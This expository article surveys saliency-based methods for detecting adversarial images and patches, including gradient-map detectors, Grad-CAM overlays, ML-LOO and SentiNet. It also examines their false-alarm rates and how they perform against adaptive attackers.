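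*Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency* (2018) stacks the gradient map onto the image as extra colour channels and trains a network to separate clean images from attacked ones. On ten ImageNet classes, this network caught 90% of FGSM images and wrongly flagged 8% of clean ones. Against two iterative versions of FGSM, it caught 91% and 94%, with false alarm rates of 9% and 7%. On CIFAR-10, it caught between 91% and 98% of attacked images.

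These results don't show how much the map contributed, because the paper has no detector trained on the image alone. The detector also did badly when trained on strong perturbations and tested on weak ones, with accuracy as low as 58% on CIFAR-10 and 60% on the ImageNet classes. If half of the test images were clean, guessing would score 50%.

Ko and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, built a detector that uses only the gradient map, not the image. For each of the ten digits in MNIST, they trained a small network to compress the 784 values of a clean image's map into 64 numbers and rebuild the map from them. The network learns what clean maps of that digit usually look like, so it rebuilds an unusual map badly. If the error exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the image as attacked.

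With an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the average AUC was 0.958 for FGSM and 0.994 for PGD. The AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image has a larger error than a randomly chosen clean one. The rebuilding networks never trained on an attacked image, so they could not have learned the marks of any particular attack.

So gradient maps change detectably, at least on handwritten digits. This may be compatible with the claim that they miss the shift, because a gradient map can become noisier in a recognisable way without showing that the evidence has moved to another part of the picture. Entropy and Hoyer sparsity, for example, both ignore position.

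Detection may also depend on the size of the perturbation. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack usually change an image less, so gradient maps might miss them. None of these three papers gives a detection rate for either attack.

### Drawing the map onto the picture

A detector can also use the map to alter the image and check whether the classifier's label changes. In *Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020) computed a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and superimposed it on the image in a proportion $\theta$. If the label changed, they treated the original image as attacked.

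Some researchers reasoned that a saliency map emphasises the object in a clean photograph, which should confirm the label, and something else in an attacked one. The reasoning about clean photographs often fails. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review of detectors, compared several kinds of map and found that a network doesn't necessarily use the salient regions of a clean image to classify it correctly. Superimposing a map on an image also alters the image, which can change the label by itself.

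Ye and colleagues combined the overlay with two simple changes to the image. One swaps the red and blue channels, and the other, which they call zero mean, subtracts the average brightness. These are results for VGG-16 on ImageNet:

| Check | Clean images flagged | FGSM detected | Carlini-Wagner detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map overlay, $\theta = 0.3$ | 21.8% | 53.5% | 63.8% |
| Colour swap | 5.2% | 70.7% | 53.6% |
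| Colour swap and map overlay, $\theta = 0.1$ | 5.7% | 69.5% | 47.8% |
| Zero mean | 6.3% | 82.8% | 63.8% |
| Zero mean and map overlay, $\theta = 0.1$ | 6.3% | 82.8% | 69.6% |
| Feature squeezing | 21.4% | 50.6% | 91.5% |

Subtracting the brightness accounted for most of the detector's performance. Adding the saliency map to that step raised detection of the Carlini-Wagner attack by six points and made no difference for FGSM. Adding the map to the colour swap made the detector slightly worse on all three measures. Feature squeezing, an earlier method that compares the classifier's predictions for an image and a simplified version of it, caught far more of the Carlini-Wagner images but also flagged more than a fifth of the clean ones.

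With ResNet-50, the overlay alone at its strongest setting flagged 77.2% of Carlini-Wagner images and 76.3% of clean ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Ye and colleagues report detecting all the attacks with more than 80% accuracy, but their detection rate for the Carlini-Wagner attack stayed below 80% in every combination of map, colour and brightness they tested.

One study left out its CIFAR-10 results, partly because saliency maps of 32 × 32 images were too poor for detection. ML-LOO, which measures the influence of each pixel separately, can detect attacks on images that small.

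### Measuring how unevenly the pixels matter

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ML-LOO*, covered one input value at a time and recorded how much the probability of the predicted class fell. If $f(x)_c$ is that probability and $x_{(i)}$ is the image with its $i$-th value set to zero, the score is

$$\phi(x)_i = f(x)_c - f(x_{(i)})_c .$$

An attack tends to move an image into an unstable region near a class boundary, where covering some pixels sharply lowers the probability and covering others raises it. This spreads out the saliency scores. The detector measures the spread with the interquartile range (IQR), the difference between the scores one quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list.

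In an invented example with four pixels, the classifier gives a clean image a probability of 0.99. Covering each pixel in turn gives 0.98, 0.99, 0.97 and 0.99, so the scores are 0.01, 0, 0.02 and 0, with an IQR of 0.015. After an attack, the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 0.60, and covering the pixels gives 0.20, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.40. The scores are now 0.40, 0.10, −0.30 and 0.20, with an IQR of 0.40. Like entropy, the IQR doesn't depend on which pixels have which scores, so the detector would still work even if the map highlighted the wrong object.

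An attacker can defeat this version by making the classifier nearly certain, because covering one pixel then barely changes the output. Yang and colleagues found that units in the middle layers still respond unevenly in such cases. The full method, ML-LOO, therefore measures the spread for units in several layers and combines the measurements with a small classifier trained on clean and attacked images.

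They tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives detection rates for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 when the detector wrongly flags 5% of clean images. The boundary attack uses only the classifier's decisions, and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a few pixels by a large amount.

| Attack | Detector trained on the same attack | Detector trained on Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
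| Carlini-Wagner | 98% | 98% |
| DeepFool | 96% | 96% |
| Boundary attack | 99% | 97% |
| JSMA | 82% | 91% |
| FGSM | 99% | 14% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that detectors trained on one attack can find others. That holds for three of the other attacks in the table, but FGSM detection fell from 99% to 14%. The detector trained on Carlini-Wagner images also caught only 48% of PGD images. FGSM and PGD limit the change to each colour value, while the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool keep the total Euclidean distance small, which may explain why training carries over between some attacks but not others.

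Detection also depends on the attack's confidence. When Yang and colleagues trained ML-LOO on Carlini-Wagner images with a range of confidence levels, it caught 94% of the most confident ones but only 21% of the least confident, again with 5% false alarms. The three competing detectors caught 6% to 10% of the least confident images. ML-LOO had caught 98% of what was apparently the same kind of image after training on that kind alone.

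ML-LOO also requires a lot of computation because it reruns the classifier for each colour value, or 150,528 times for a 224 × 224 photograph. Yang and colleagues suggest covering only a random sample of the pixels.

In vision transformers, attention maps might reveal attacks with less computation. Wu and colleagues found that attacked images have different attention regions from clean ones, but whether the difference is useful depends on how often clean images also have unusual attention.

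### How many alarms are correct?

The answer depends on how common attacks are, and most images in ordinary use are probably clean. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacked images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and one image in 1,000 is attacked. Among 100,000 images, the detector would flag 95 of the 100 attacked images and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, would be correct.

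The same calculation gives the share of correct alarms for the detectors above, again with one attack in 1,000 images:

| Detector and attack | Attacked images detected | Clean images flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image with gradient map, FGSM, ten ImageNet classes | 90% | 8% | 1.1% |
| Zero mean and map overlay, FGSM, ImageNet | 82.8% | 6.3% | 1.3% |
| ML-LOO, Carlini-Wagner, CIFAR-10 | 98% | 5% | 1.9% |
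| ML-LOO, Carlini-Wagner, CIFAR-10, stricter threshold | 86% | 1% | 7.9% |
| ML-LOO trained on Carlini-Wagner, FGSM, CIFAR-10 | 14% | 5% | 0.3% |

The datasets and attack strengths differ, so the table isn't a ranking of the methods. In every row, more than nine alarms in ten are false. For half of its alarms to be correct, a detector that catches 95% of attacked images could flag only about one clean image in 1,050. ML-LOO's tests used 1,000 clean images, too few to measure a rate that low.

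If one image in ten were attacked, 68% of the first detector's alarms would be correct. A detector is therefore more useful where attacks are common, or where an alarm leads to a slower check instead of a rejection.

The AUC can obscure this problem because it covers all possible thresholds, including those with far too many false alarms. ML-LOO had an AUC of 0.981 against JSMA on CIFAR-10, but it caught only 46% of the attacked images when it flagged 1% of clean ones. Ko and Lim's high AUC on handwritten digits could similarly come with a modest detection rate at a strict threshold.

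### When the attacker knows about the detector

Attackers who know about a detector can try to fool it and the classifier at the same time. Let $J_f$ be the classifier's loss for the true class $y$ and $J_d$ the detector's loss for the answer "attacked". At each step, the attacker updates the image by

$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\Big(x_n + \alpha\big[(1-\sigma)\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x J_f(x_n,y) + \sigma\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x J_d(x_n,\text{attacked})\big]\Big).$$

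Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\sigma$ sets the weight given to fooling the detector, and the clipping keeps the perturbation within $\epsilon$. Raising the first loss makes the classifier more likely to be wrong, and raising the second does the same for the detector.

*Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency* describes this attack and reports that two earlier detectors fell to almost 0% accuracy when attackers took them into account. In one test, attackers without access to the detector's weights trained an imitation on separate data, and 98% of the perturbations they computed on it fooled the real detector. The paper includes no such test of its own detector. Yang and colleagues argue that this detector's design is also vulnerable, because an attacker can fool both networks together.

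A gradient map makes this attack slightly harder to compute. The detector's loss depends on the map, which is already a gradient, so the attacker needs second derivatives. A smooth copy of the network, like the one Ghorbani and colleagues used for their map-targeted attacks, would provide them. Yap and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, and Ko and Lim didn't test their detectors against an attacker who knew about the detector, though Ye and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the colour swap could plan for it.

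Yang and colleagues tested ML-LOO against an attacker with full knowledge of the detector. The attack minimised the size of the perturbation, plus a penalty for leaving the classifier correct and another for spreading the scores enough to raise an alarm. The attacker increased the second penalty until the detector stopped responding, if it ever did. The standard deviation (SD) is a smooth alternative to the IQR:

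| Detector | Classifier fooled | Detector fooled | Both fooled | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | – | 0.31 |
| Spread at the output only, SD | 93% | 100% | 93% | 0.43 |
| ML-LOO with SD | 52% | 100% | 52% | 1.23 |
| ML-LOO with IQR | 58% | 78% | 36% | 1.07 |

The attack almost completely defeated the single-layer version. It fooled the full method on only about a third to a half of the images, and it needed perturbations more than three times as large as without a detector. The full method therefore did much better than pixel deflection, whose accuracy Athalye and Carlini reduced to 0%.

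The lowest figure, 36%, probably understates how often the detector can be fooled. The IQR has no convenient gradient, so the attacker used the SD instead, and a closer approximation might have worked more often. Even the 52% may be too low, because the attack penalises distance but sets no limit on it. With a large enough change, an attacker could turn the picture into an ordinary photograph of something else, so when an attack fails, it is because the search missed a change that would work, and a better search might have found one.

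The perturbations were also still small. A Euclidean distance of 1.23, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 5.7 brightness levels, less than the 8 that many other tests allow.

### Finding a patch

An adversarial patch should be easier to detect, because all of its influence comes from one small region. *SentiNet* (2018) uses this to detect patches without knowing how the attacker made them. It uses Grad-CAM to find the regions that most influence the prediction, which may include a patch as well as ordinary parts of the scene. It then pastes each region onto a set of clean test images and compares the classifier's response with its normal behaviour on clean images.

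Suppose a classifier labels a street scene "toaster" because of a printed sticker. If we paste the sticker onto 100 unrelated photographs, the classifier might label 90 of them "toaster". If we instead paste a dog's head cut from a clean photograph, it might label only 20 of them "dog", because most of the photographs still contain plenty of evidence for their own class. Covering part of a photograph can itself change the label, so a fair test has to account for this, for example by also pasting a meaningless patch of the same size.

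SentiNet requires more of the saliency map than ML-LOO does, because Grad-CAM has to highlight the patch. The map can be imprecise, since the pasting test can reject ordinary regions. But if the map misses the patch, SentiNet pastes only harmless regions and does not flag the image.

An attacker can make that happen. In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, Subramanya and colleagues created patches that change the predicted class without being highlighted. One way to compute such a patch is to add a penalty for saliency inside it. If $P$ is the set of map cells that the patch covers, $u$ the class the attacker wants, $M_u$ the map for that class and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty, the attacker looks for the patch $p$ that solves

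$$\min_{p}\; J\big(\theta, x_p, u\big) + \lambda \sum_{i\in P} M_u(i),$$

where $x_p$ is the image with the patch in place.

A patch can determine the class while even a CAM highlights another part of the image, because each cell in the last layer depends on a wide area of the image and the patch can raise activations in cells elsewhere. If the patch is in the first of four cells, an ordinary attack might give a map of (5, 0, 0, 0), while one that hides the patch from the map might give (0, 0, 5, 0), which adds up to the same class score of 5.

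The first layer of a network is a better place to look for a patch, because each activation there depends on only a few neighbouring pixels. *Detecting Multiple Adversarial Patches on CNNs by Spanning Saliency Thresholds* (2025) introduces SpaNN, a detector that applies a series of thresholds to the first layer's activations. Each threshold produces a map of the locations where the activation exceeds it. SpaNN groups these locations into clusters and passes measurements of the clusters to a classifier, which labels the image as attacked or clean. The computation doesn't grow with the number of patches the defender expects.

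Using many thresholds makes evasion harder. If a detector marks only activations above 0.5, an attacker can design a patch whose activations stay at 0.45. With thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the same patch still forms a cluster at the first two. The paper reports that this makes SpaNN robust against white-box attacks, based on tests with four datasets for classification and object detection.

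An independent attack on SpaNN would be a stronger test, since earlier patch defences have had weaknesses. Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, described both defences that remove visible, localised perturbations from an image and attacks that bypass those defences.
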